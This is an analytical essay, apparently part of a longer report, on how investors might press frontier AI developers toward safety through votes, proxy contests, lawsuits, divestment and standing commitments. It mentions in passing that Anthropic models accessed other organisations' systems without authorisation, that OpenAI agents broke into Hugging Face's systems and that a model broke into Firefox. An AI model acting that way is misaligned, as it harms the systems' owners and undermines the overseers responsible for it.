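At most large US companies, a director who gets less than half of the votes cast must offer to resign. The board can accept or refuse, and usually announces its decision within 30 to 90 days, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). A "vote no" campaign asks shareholders to oppose particular directors without nominating replacements. The organisers don't have to print a voting card, because a public letter a few weeks before the meeting is enough. Their main expense is staff time.

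Directors almost always win shareholder votes. Boardroom Alpha tracked 8,167 director votes up to 21 May 2026, and 18 directors, or about one in 450, received less than half the vote.

In 2026, after Amazon left seven proposals off its ballot, SOC Investment Group organised votes against members of its governance committee, partly because one of the missing proposals concerned responsible AI. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, reports that the directors kept 90% to 94% support. Majority Action opposed directors at four utilities that were retreating from climate commitments, in some cases to power data centres with gas, and those directors received 89% to 98% support.

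Shareholders objected much more strongly when companies restricted their own rights. Several Texas companies had changed their bylaws so that only holders of at least 3% of the shares could sue on the company's behalf. Westcott found that 57% of votes went against the governance committee chair at Service Corporation International, 45% at South Plains Financial and 39% at Southwest Airlines. Large asset managers will evidently oppose a director at short notice, but so far they have done so over shareholder rights, pay or missed meetings.

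A campaign that falls short may still have some effect. *Exit or Voice?* (Saint-Jean, 2025), a study of US mutual funds' votes and holdings, found that shareholder pressure worked particularly well when directors were up for re-election. Directors at Amazon and Microsoft stand for re-election every year, but at Alphabet and Meta the founders' votes decide the result.

### Contests for board seats

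An investor that wants to do more than cast a protest vote can nominate its own board candidates, which starts a proxy contest. Since 2022, US companies have had to list both sides' candidates on one voting card, so shareholders can choose some from each side. According to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026), this has made it easier to win a single seat but much harder to win a majority of the board.

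Most contests now end before a vote. Of the 98 campaigns that Saffari counted as concluded in 2026, six reached a ballot, and activists gained 57 of their 58 seats by settlement. Stoyanov (2026), in *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026*, puts the average time to a settlement at 36 days in the first half of the year, up from 16.6 a year earlier. *Uneasy Handshakes*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives 79 to 88 days for campaigns between 2023 and 2026, measured from the first public disclosure and excluding those that lasted more than a year. The studies probably measure from different starting points. By either measure, a settlement takes one to three months, enough time for the release of one new flagship model, perhaps two.

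Those averages leave out campaigns that won no seat. About 17% of campaigns in early 2026 won a seat, down from 27% a year earlier, according to *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Older research on hedge funds found a higher success rate, but by a looser standard. *The Early Returns to International Hedge Fund Activism* (Becht, Franks and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,740 engagements between 2000 and 2010. Activists achieved at least one of their aims in 53% of them, with rates of 61% in North America and 18% in Asia. About a quarter of the engagements involved two or more activists pursuing the same company, and these did especially well.

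The 53% is not much above the 45% that PRI's coalitions achieved, although hedge funds buy large stakes and choose targets they expect to profit from. They also ask for different things, such as the sale of a division, which a company can complete and an outsider can verify.

Hedge funds need to profit from their campaigns to cover the costs. Gantchev (2010), in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism*, estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy fight cost $10.71 million on average. According to Booth (2025), budgets for the 2025 season were smaller, at about $1.8 million for activists and $4.6 million for companies. Persuading Amazon to be more careful about AI would earn no return unless the market came to value careful companies more highly. A safety campaign would therefore need a donor, or a fund that treats the expense as advertising.

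### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, an investment firm managing about $250 million, won three of ExxonMobil's twelve board seats in 2021 while owning 0.02% of the shares. It argued that Exxon was neglecting the shift away from fossil fuels, that this would eventually cost shareholders money, and that the board lacked the expertise to change course.

Engine No. 1 announced its campaign at Exxon in December 2020, with early support from a Californian teachers' pension fund and the Church of England's endowment. Its head of engagement, Charles Penner, had been considering the idea since before he joined the firm earlier that year, so the preparation took longer than the public fight. On 22 January 2021, Exxon's chief executive and lead independent director told Engine No. 1 on a video call that its four candidates were not qualified, but Penner insisted on all four.

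Exxon then tried to win over shareholders without giving up the seats. In February it set up a low-carbon business with a $3 billion budget through 2025. It added directors it had chosen and, in early March, settled with D.E. Shaw, a much larger hedge fund that had also demanded changes. The New York Times' *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021) reports that Engine No. 1 briefly feared the settlement would lose it the support of big investors. By April the large public pension funds of California and New York State were backing Engine No. 1.

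The three largest shareholders, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together owned about a fifth of Exxon. All three backed at least two of the challengers (Stronski and Grossman's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021)), as did the two main firms that advise on voting. At the meeting on 26 May, Exxon called an unexpected one-hour recess while both sides telephoned investors. A week later it confirmed that a third challenger had won (Associated Press' *Challengers unseat third Exxon board member in climate fight* (2021)).

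Engine No. 1 had budgeted $30 million. Herbst-Bayliss of Reuters later put the actual cost at about $12.5 million, while The New York Times reported more than $15 million. Exxon expected to spend about $35 million above its usual costs, according to *Exxon, activist spend over $65 million in battle for oil giant's future*.

The campaign took under six months, but Exxon's conduct afterwards is less impressive. In May 2024 it completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, an oil producer, and the three new directors did not stop it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) reports that Exxon's output in the Permian Basin rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million, with 2 million planned for 2027. In January 2024 Exxon sued shareholders who had proposed faster emissions cuts, and it continued the case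 after they withdrew the proposal. In December 2025 it cut planned low-carbon spending from $30 billion to $20 billion (Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025)).

The $20 billion is still several times the budget Exxon announced during the contest. The company also expects to meet its 2030 targets for emissions per unit of output four years early, according to S&P Global's *ExxonMobil to moderate low-carbon investments, conditional on policy support* (2025). Those targets don't cover the emissions from burning the oil it sells, which are far larger. When oil prices rose after 2021, three directors out of twelve didn't have the votes to hold production back, and apparently didn't want to.

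An AI developer's board would face a similar temptation whenever a new model promised a lot of revenue. Directors owe their duty to the company, not to whoever nominated them, so an investor has to choose candidates who would want caution even when it is expensive.

Winning enough votes would also be harder now. Exxon's shareholders were unhappy about weak returns, but Amazon's and Microsoft's shareholders may not have that complaint. ISS, one of the two main voting advisers, backed 68% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and 13% in 2026, by Westcott's count.

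### Activists who want more AI

Hedge funds now campaign about AI, mostly to ask companies to use more of it. *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes three campaigns from early 2026. In February, Starboard Value told the travel site TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster. In March, Irenic Capital told Snap, which runs Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". Elliott Management asked the London Stock Exchange Group only to explain its AI strategy better. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) found that 46% of campaigns at technology companies in the first half of the year included demands about strategy, many of them about AI.

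The companies responded quickly. TripAdvisor gave Starboard four of ten board seats, and Snap announced a month after Irenic's letter that it would cut 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. Snap's public shares carry no votes, so Irenic could not have forced the change. The founders probably wanted to cut costs already, and the letter gave them a reason to do it then. An investor seeking caution at Alphabet or Meta would need the founders to be as receptive.

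None of these companies builds frontier models, so the campaigns affect frontier risk mainly by increasing demand for them. The campaigns also show boards which kind of AI request has financial backing.

### Special meetings and the rules on acting together

Investors who can't wait for the annual meeting can sometimes call a special one if they hold enough shares. Boardroom Alpha found that boards' proposals to let holders of 25% call a meeting passed with more than 95% support in 2026, while shareholders' proposals for lower thresholds, often 10%, typically got 30% to 40%. The three largest index managers together hold about a fifth of Microsoft and about a fifth of Amazon, so they would fall short of a 25% threshold even if they all signed the request, and the disclosure rules discourage them from signing.

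In the United States, anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it. A passive holder files a short form, Schedule 13G. A holder that intends to influence control of the company must file the much longer Schedule 13D and keep it up to date within days. Losing passive status would be a serious administrative burden for an index manager that owns more than 5% of thousands of companies.

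On 11 February 2025, SEC staff widened the range of conduct that can make a holder lose its passive status (Gibson Dunn's *The Passive/Aggressive Investor* (2025)). The law firm Dorsey explains that a manager may lose it by telling a company how the company falls short of the manager's voting policy and stating or implying that the manager will oppose directors unless the company changes. BlackRock and Vanguard stopped meeting companies. BlackRock resumed on 24 February and Vanguard in early March, according to *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025).

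The pause lasted less than a month, but the meetings changed. Skadden's *Prepare for Changes to the Shareholder Engagement Process* (2025) told companies to expect managers to read out disclaimers and avoid saying how they would vote. Managers can still vote against a director, but they have lost the chance to warn the company beforehand, and that warning is what is most likely to get it to act before the vote. A manager could probably still give the warning by publishing a general rule, for instance that it opposes the responsible committee chair at any AI developer that does not disclose serious incidents.

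Investors who agree to act as a group in buying, holding, voting or selling shares must also report if their combined holdings exceed 5%. The SEC said in 2023 that investors don't become a group merely by talking to each other or meeting management together. In practice the rule restrains the few managers with enough votes to influence the result, but it hardly affects pension funds. Five percent of a $2 trillion company is $100 billion, and a dozen large funds could cooperate without reaching that.

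### Going to court

The table compares four legal steps open to shareholders.

| Legal step | What the shareholder needs | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit to restore an excluded proposal | A proposal that met the filing rules | Weeks | Six in 2026: three settled, one won, two lost |
| Demand for records | Any number of shares and a proper purpose | Five business days for an answer, then months in court | Blue Bell's board minutes |
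| Suit over failed oversight | Shares owned when the failure happened, and evidence of bad faith | Roughly two to four years | Boeing, $237.5 million |
| Securities fraud suit | Shares bought while the company misled investors | Often more than three years | Google+, $350 million |

Lawsuits over excluded shareholder proposals are fast because the judge has to decide before the annual meeting. In 2026 AT&T and PepsiCo settled by putting the proposals on their ballots, and Axon agreed to the disclosure its shareholder wanted. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to print a proposal from New York State's pension fund, while a court in Washington let Chubb and UnitedHealth leave out the proposals they had received. Winning a suit only gets the proposal put to a vote, and the one AT&T restored got 28.7%.

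The demand for records is the most useful of the four for an investor worried about AI. Delaware law, which governs Alphabet and Anthropic, lets any shareholder make one for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. There is no minimum holding period. Someone who bought one Anthropic share in November could now ask for the minutes of board meetings that discussed unauthorised access by Anthropic's models to other organisations' systems. The company could argue that the request lacked a proper purpose, and a judge would then have to decide.

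Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder must now describe the purpose of a request in more detail and can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received, and rarely emails. Formal documents can still be enough to support a lawsuit. After a deadly listeria outbreak in 2015, a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell obtained minutes that contained no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to go ahead in 2019, largely because of that gap.

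The suit against Blue Bell's directors was an oversight claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and argues that the directors acted in bad faith. To win, the shareholder must show that the directors made no real effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignored warnings. A board that received monthly reports on model safety but made poor decisions would almost certainly defeat such a claim.

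The case against Boeing's directors was unusually strong. The company's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in September 2021, and two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and set up an ombudsperson programme. Those reforms came about three years after the first crash. At the current pace, the AI time horizon would double roughly ten times in that period.

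Litigation has nevertheless won governance changes at Alphabet that votes could not. Shareholders sued in January 2019 over its handling of sexual harassment claims, and in September 2020 Alphabet agreed to spend $310 million on diversity programmes and to limit confidentiality agreements. In 2025 it settled a 2021 suit over antitrust compliance by promising to spend $500 million over ten years and to create a board committee on risk and compliance. The founders have enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal for a new committee, but their votes do not decide lawsuits. If the committee's remit came to include frontier AI, the lawsuit would have done more for AI oversight than the shareholder proposal on the subject, which won 3.7% of the vote.

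Shareholders of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. At a listed company, the shareholders bringing such a suit must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which a medium-sized pension fund could easily hold. But the legal standard is lenient, and directors will usually meet it if they made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest.

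Texas allows far higher barriers. A company there can require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf, and 12 of the companies that moved to the state in 2026 chose a threshold of 1% or 3%, according to Westcott. When a Southwest shareholder with 100 shares sued over the end of free checked bags, a federal court upheld the threshold and dismissed the case. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. SpaceX could use this rule to make oversight suits nearly impossible.

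Securities fraud suits, like the underwriters' checks before a listing, concern what a developer tells investors, not how safe its models are. In October 2018, shareholders sued Alphabet for concealing a flaw that had exposed user data on Google+, its social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million in February 2024, more than five years later. A developer that hid a serious AI incident could face a similar claim, though most suits about AI statements so far have accused companies of exaggerating what their AI can do.

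### Why selling changes so little

Selling is the quickest step of all. Its effect depends on who buys the shares and how much cheaper they have to be.

Suppose the stock market is worth $100 billion and AI companies make up $25 billion of it. Investors who object to those companies own 2% of everything, including $0.5 billion of AI shares, which they sell to buy other shares. The other investors' portfolios are worth $98 billion, and their AI holdings rise from $24.5 billion (25%) to $25 billion (25.5%). Few of them would demand much of a discount for such a small change, especially since AI shares and other shares tend to rise and fall together.

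Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, use a formula of this kind with realistic numbers to calculate that divestment raises the avoided companies' cost of capital, the return that investors require, by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The result depends on how much money belongs to socially conscious investors (less than 2% of the US market), how many companies they avoid (about a quarter) and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest.

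A company that earns $10 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion if investors require an 8% return. If divestment raises that return to 8.0044%, the company is worth about $69 million less, a fall of 0.05%. A $1 billion project then has to earn $80.044 million a year to be worth building, up from $80 million, and hardly any projects fall between those figures. Even if far more money is assumed to be invested ethically, the effect is only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

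Their estimate may be too low for AI. It assumes that the companies investors avoid are numerous and varied, with close substitutes, but only a few frontier developers are listed. But the effect could be several times larger and still make no real difference to a training budget. Refusing to buy new shares when a company lists affects it more directly, though Anthropic had no trouble finding other buyers.

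A sale also transfers the votes, usually to somebody who cares less about the issue than the seller did.

### Comparing voice with exit

Economists call selling "exit" and voting or engagement "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each company either stays dirty and causes harm or pays to become clean. Some investors in the model give a small positive weight to other people's welfare.

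Suppose the $125 billion company does $10 billion of harm to the world and could prevent it for $4 billion. A shareholder with $1,250 of stock owns one hundred-millionth of the company, so they would lose $40 if it prevented the harm. The world would gain $6 billion, net of the cost. If the shareholder values a dollar to strangers at one hundred-millionth of a dollar of their own, that gain is worth $60 to them, which is more than the $40 they would lose, so they vote to prevent the harm. When most shareholders are at least this altruistic, a binding vote gives the best result for society.

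Selling shares works much less well in the model. A manager who cares only about the share price will clean up if staying dirty lowers the company's value by more than $4 billion. Divestment at today's levels lowers it by about $69 million, less than a fiftieth of that. Each investor who sells also bears a cost for a tiny effect, so only the most altruistic sell, and only if they are willing to pay for most of the clean-up themselves.

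The result for voice rests on assumptions that do not hold for AI. It assumes that the vote is binding, that everyone knows how large the harm is, and that each company's harm is separate. If one AI developer held back, a rival might release a similar model, and the world would then gain much less than $10 billion from that developer's restraint. Most importantly, the result requires the majority to want the clean option. No AI proposal has come close to a majority, though this may reflect the asset managers who cast the votes, many of whom believe the law lets them consider only financial returns.

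Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that voice has limits. It is impossible when one person holds most of the votes, and they give Mark Zuckerberg as an example. If most investors are purely selfish, exit does better than voice, although neither usually gives the best result. They also think exit is better at changing opinion, because a vote makes news at most twice, while a divestment campaign makes news every time a well-known institution joins.

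Other researchers think investors don't have to choose between engagement and selling. Becht (2025) argues in *Voice Through Divestment* that announcing a sale can move share prices more than the sale itself would, and can strengthen the investors who stay. Saint-Jean found that the threat to sell worked mainly at companies where the chief executive's wealth depends heavily on the share price. In a model in *The Dual Strategy of Exclusion and Engagement* (Ayalasomayajula and Jondeau, 2025), investors with about 22.5% of market wealth can change companies that are capable of reform by engaging with them and holding more of their shares. Divestment alone would need 80%, but 22.5% is still more than ten times the share of the US market that Berk and van Binsbergen count as socially conscious.

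A threat to sell would carry more weight if investors acted together, but they rarely do. A practitioner quoted in Mirova Research Center's *What makes shareholder engagement successful?* blames the rules on acting in concert, which stop shareholders from agreeing to sell unless they declare it first. Each fund can still announce its own conditions. A fund can't threaten to sell shares it has already sold, so it does better to first publish a deadline and a test that anyone can check. For example, it could say that it will sell in six months unless the developer lets an outside evaluator examine its next model before release.

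## Whether slow engagement can still matter

A fund that gives a developer six months to admit an outside evaluator allows time for about three more flagship models. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models would triple before the deadline. Most methods that investors use take longer than six months. The value of a slow method depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime and whether the result still applies to the models that exist at the end.

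### Campaign length measured in doublings

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/d) during a campaign of D months. The table shows this growth for several methods, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the seven months it measured in 2025, and a much slower twelve months. The last row is hypothetical.

| Method | Length | Growth if d = 3.6 | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 12 |
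|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coordinated campaign | 26 months | 150-fold | 13-fold | 4.5-fold |
| First vote on a proposal by a buyer at Anthropic's listing | About 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Median successful request by one large investor | 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold | 2-fold |
| Average settlement with an activist, early 2026 | 36 days | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| A very quick step | 24 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |

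At the fast pace, the average coordinated campaign lasts just over seven doublings, the 18-month wait for a vote lasts five, and the 24-day step lasts about 0.2.

The best public models can now manage tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. If the fast pace held, they would reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, by the end of an average coordinated campaign. They would reach about nine working weeks at the seven-month pace and about three at the twelve-month pace. Nobody has measured tasks anywhere near 4,000 hours, so that figure is a long extrapolation. But even at the slowest pace, the technology would change noticeably during the campaign.

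The doubling time makes little difference to a request about a particular model, because about thirteen flagships will come out during a 26-month campaign however much each improves on the last. The doubling time matters more for a request about rules, because the people writing them need some idea of what the models will be able to do. Anthropic (2026) describes the same difficulty in gathering evidence. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models' knowledge of biology was dangerous, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

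### A rough model of useful months

A quick method is not necessarily better, since it may fail more often. One way to compare methods is to estimate how long, on average, a change would be in place before it is needed:

useful months = success rate × (months until the change is needed − length of the campaign)

A campaign counts as zero if it would end after the change is needed. The table compares PRI's coordinated campaigns, which averaged a 52.7% success rate and a length of 26 months, with a hypothetical method that takes six months and succeeds 20% of the time.

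| Months until the change is needed | 26 months, 52.7% success | 6 months, 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 17.9 | 10.8 |

The two methods break even at about 38 months. An investor who expects to need a safeguard within three years should therefore prefer the quick method, even though it fails four times out of five.

The formula has several faults, which bias its result in different directions. It uses the average length of a campaign, but campaigns vary. If half of them took 13 months and half took 39, the average would still be 26, but accounting for that variation would give 2.9 useful months instead of zero for a change needed in 24 months.

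Nobody knows when a given safeguard will be needed. Suppose the date is equally likely to be 12 or 60 months away, an average of 36. The slow campaign then yields an average of 9.0 useful months and the quick method 6.0, whereas the quick method does better if the date is known to be 36 months away. But all of the slow campaign's value comes from the 60-month case, since the campaign is worth nothing if the safeguard is needed in 12 months.

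Engagement that succeeds late also has some value. A safety framework that a company adopts two months after it first needed one still covers the next model, unless the harm in between was irreversible. A willing company also needs less time than the 26 months.

Other faults make the slow campaign look better than it is. If three-quarters of its successes would have happened anyway, as in the experiment with letters about climate targets, the 5.3 months shrink to 1.3. The quick method would need a similar reduction. PRI's successes were mostly policies and disclosures, and a company needs time to put a policy into practice, so a framework that arrives a month before the danger would contribute very little. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and, 20 months later, in May 2025, activated the stricter safeguards it called for.

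The formula is better for comparing methods than for forecasting. An investor can also use more than one method. It could make a quick request for disclosure while running a slow campaign for a board committee, and what the company disclosed could strengthen the case for the committee.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Those who argue that engagement is too slow often add that it would achieve little even if it succeeded. Suppose a developer holds back a model that would have done $10 billion of expected harm, and its customers switch to a rival whose similar model does $8 billion. The world gains $2 billion, and the developer loses all of the revenue. This effect, called competitive leakage, wipes out 80% of the benefit here.

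A fund that owns every listed developer bears less of the cost than the example suggests. If customers moved from Anthropic to Google, much of the profit would stay in the fund's portfolio. Asking for restraint would therefore cost the fund less than it would cost a founder, but the extra safety would still be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that restraint by one company could even do harm, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and it depends on rivals being close behind and less careful. The policy admits that the situation had not yet arisen.

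Many people who build the models agree about the pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that could come from automating AI research. It adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

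Six weeks later, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Their proposals rely on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic's prospectus takes the same position as these proposals, though Mowshowitz notes that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own.

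One recent case suggests that a company can slow down alone for a short time without falling behind. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Within weeks of that report, it released GPT-6 Astra, which took the lead on Epoch's index. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks. A six-month pause would set a company back much further, so the argument about leakage is much stronger against long delays than against a short pause to fix a particular fault.

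Leakage also depends on what investors ask for. Few customers would leave a developer because it reported an incident or gave an evaluator access. Some safeguards may even spread to competitors. Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and costs no more to implement. An investor who persuaded OpenAI to adopt such a safeguard might therefore get it at Anthropic too, although Anthropic does not promise to delay a model until it has caught up.

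Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' level of protection, and to delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Investors who own shares in several developers could help create that evidence by asking each of them to publish its safety case. But one developer's refusal would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

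Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It argues that legal uncertainty discourages such cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports the same worry inside the laboratories. In September 2026, days after the chief executives' statements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Investors who asked all four to slow down could attract similar accusations, as climate coalitions already have. Asking all four to publish the same information would carry much less legal risk.

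### Commitments that outlast a model

A standing commitment is a rule that a company adopts and then applies to every later model. Examples include a safety framework, a duty to report incidents, a yearly audit, and a board committee with the power to stop a release. An investor who wins such a commitment after 26 months has missed the models released in the meantime, but the rule can still cover later ones.

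The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI research tool drafted and Andrew Maynard edited, argues that ethics boards, public consultation and voluntary principles cannot work when capabilities jump every month and companies guard their secrets. This is persuasive for a body that has to deliberate about each new model from scratch, but less so for a rule that takes effect without a new debate, such as a ban on release until an outsider has tested the model.

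Anthropic's requirement to publish Risk Reports is a good example of a rule that can keep up with AI development, since its deadlines don't depend on what the models can do. The company must publish a report every three to six months. At the present rate, that is one report for every two or three flagship models the industry releases. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last report, it must explain how that changes the assessment. For certain models it uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without human help, it has 30 days to do so.

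Safety frameworks show that one company's standing commitment can spread to other companies and into law. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its publication. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have done so since, and add that the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's framework also led its staff to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

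Much of this is a company's assessment of its own policy, and neither account credits investors with any of it. Still, a slow campaign for such a rule could matter more than a quick win on one model.

Starting early also has a drawback, because the investor has to ask for rules about models that nobody has built. Anthropic defined its lower safety levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, since it could not say which safeguards would suit models several generations away. It also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. An early request should therefore settle the procedures and let the technical tests be updated later.

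### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

One objection to standing commitments is that companies can drop them. Anthropic's original policy implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. After 29 months, on 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a version that did not. If an investor had started a campaign in September 2023 to get a rival to make the same commitment, and the campaign had taken the average 26 months, the rival would have agreed three months before Anthropic dropped it.

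The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves protection strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model into the second group. The company publishes a list of safety goals but says they are not hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

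Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, and investors who read only the headline would have overestimated it. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause that at first covered only an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy widened the clause so that Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

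Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now think such promises by AI laboratories are worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. A promise to pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They worry, though, that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

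Both reactions are reasonable, but "worthless" goes too far. Anthropic kept every safeguard it had built and gave up only promises about expensive future ones. If other companies behave the same way, investors should value working safeguards more than pledges, and should ask companies to start building safeguards immediately.

Commitments can also change with little warning. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, for a total of seven revisions in 32 months. Under the February version, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. An investor could ask that any change weakening the policy require 90 days' notice and the trust's consent. Neither requirement would slow the company down as long as it kept its commitments.

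State law also gives some protection. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This makes a voluntary rule enforceable while it is in the framework, but a company that rewrites the rule first has not broken it. A commitment in a court settlement, like Alphabet's promise of a risk and compliance committee, is probably harder to drop than a voluntary one.

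### Laws that bind every developer

A law avoids much of the leakage between companies because rivals in the same country have to follow it too. Developers abroad may not have to, and a US law would not have stopped anyone from downloading the Chinese model that broke into Firefox. Investors can support laws through public statements, evidence to legislators and meetings with officials, even if they own no shares in the developers.

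The clearest example is the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023). In February 2023, 149 investors who managed or advised on $1.66 trillion asked the European Union to strengthen its proposed AI Act. They wanted the Act to require companies that build or use AI to assess its effects on human rights and publish the results, to fully ban identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies in public places, and to include no blanket exemption for national security.

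The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, 18 months after the investors' statement, and included weaker versions of some of their requests. Public bodies and certain private users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Police may still use live facial recognition in public for some purposes, and the act kept the national security exemption. The European Parliament and many campaign groups had wanted similar changes, and no study appears to have separated the investors' influence from theirs.

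The statement did not mention catastrophic risk. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models entered the act separately, after ChatGPT had made such models a political issue. Legislators can also weaken a law after passing it. Amnesty International and eight other organisations said that a package of amendments agreed in May 2026 weakened the act, and asked the Parliament and member states to reject it.

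In California, the investors who made themselves heard opposed stricter rules. Technology investors and industry groups harshly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, claiming that it would stifle innovation, TIME reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, became law a year later. Investors were far from the only opponents of SB 1047, so the veto does not prove that they have more influence when they oppose a law. But pension funds that want stricter rules will probably face opposition from venture capital firms, which have more money at stake and follow the subject more closely.

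Few large investors seem to be taking part in the current debates. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams found them largely absent from the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, where policymakers asked mainly for better evidence of risk. Both think investors could supply some of this evidence, because investors can see how AI affects profits across many companies and countries. Investors could provide evidence on fraud, lawsuits or lost jobs this way, but the accounts of portfolio companies contain almost no evidence about a risk that has never materialised.

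*AI Stewardship in Motion* attributes the slow response in the United States partly to narrower interpretations of fund managers' legal duties and to political scrutiny of ESG issues. Both could discourage managers from lobbying for AI rules as much as from voting for them. Public pension funds and religious investors have more freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. An investor can sign such a letter in days rather than years.

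Laws are rarely quick either. The AI Act came into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a period that would span about eleven doublings at today's pace. Technical standards can take even longer. The international standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls far too long in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). An investor who joins a debate when a bill is close to a vote avoids most of that wait.

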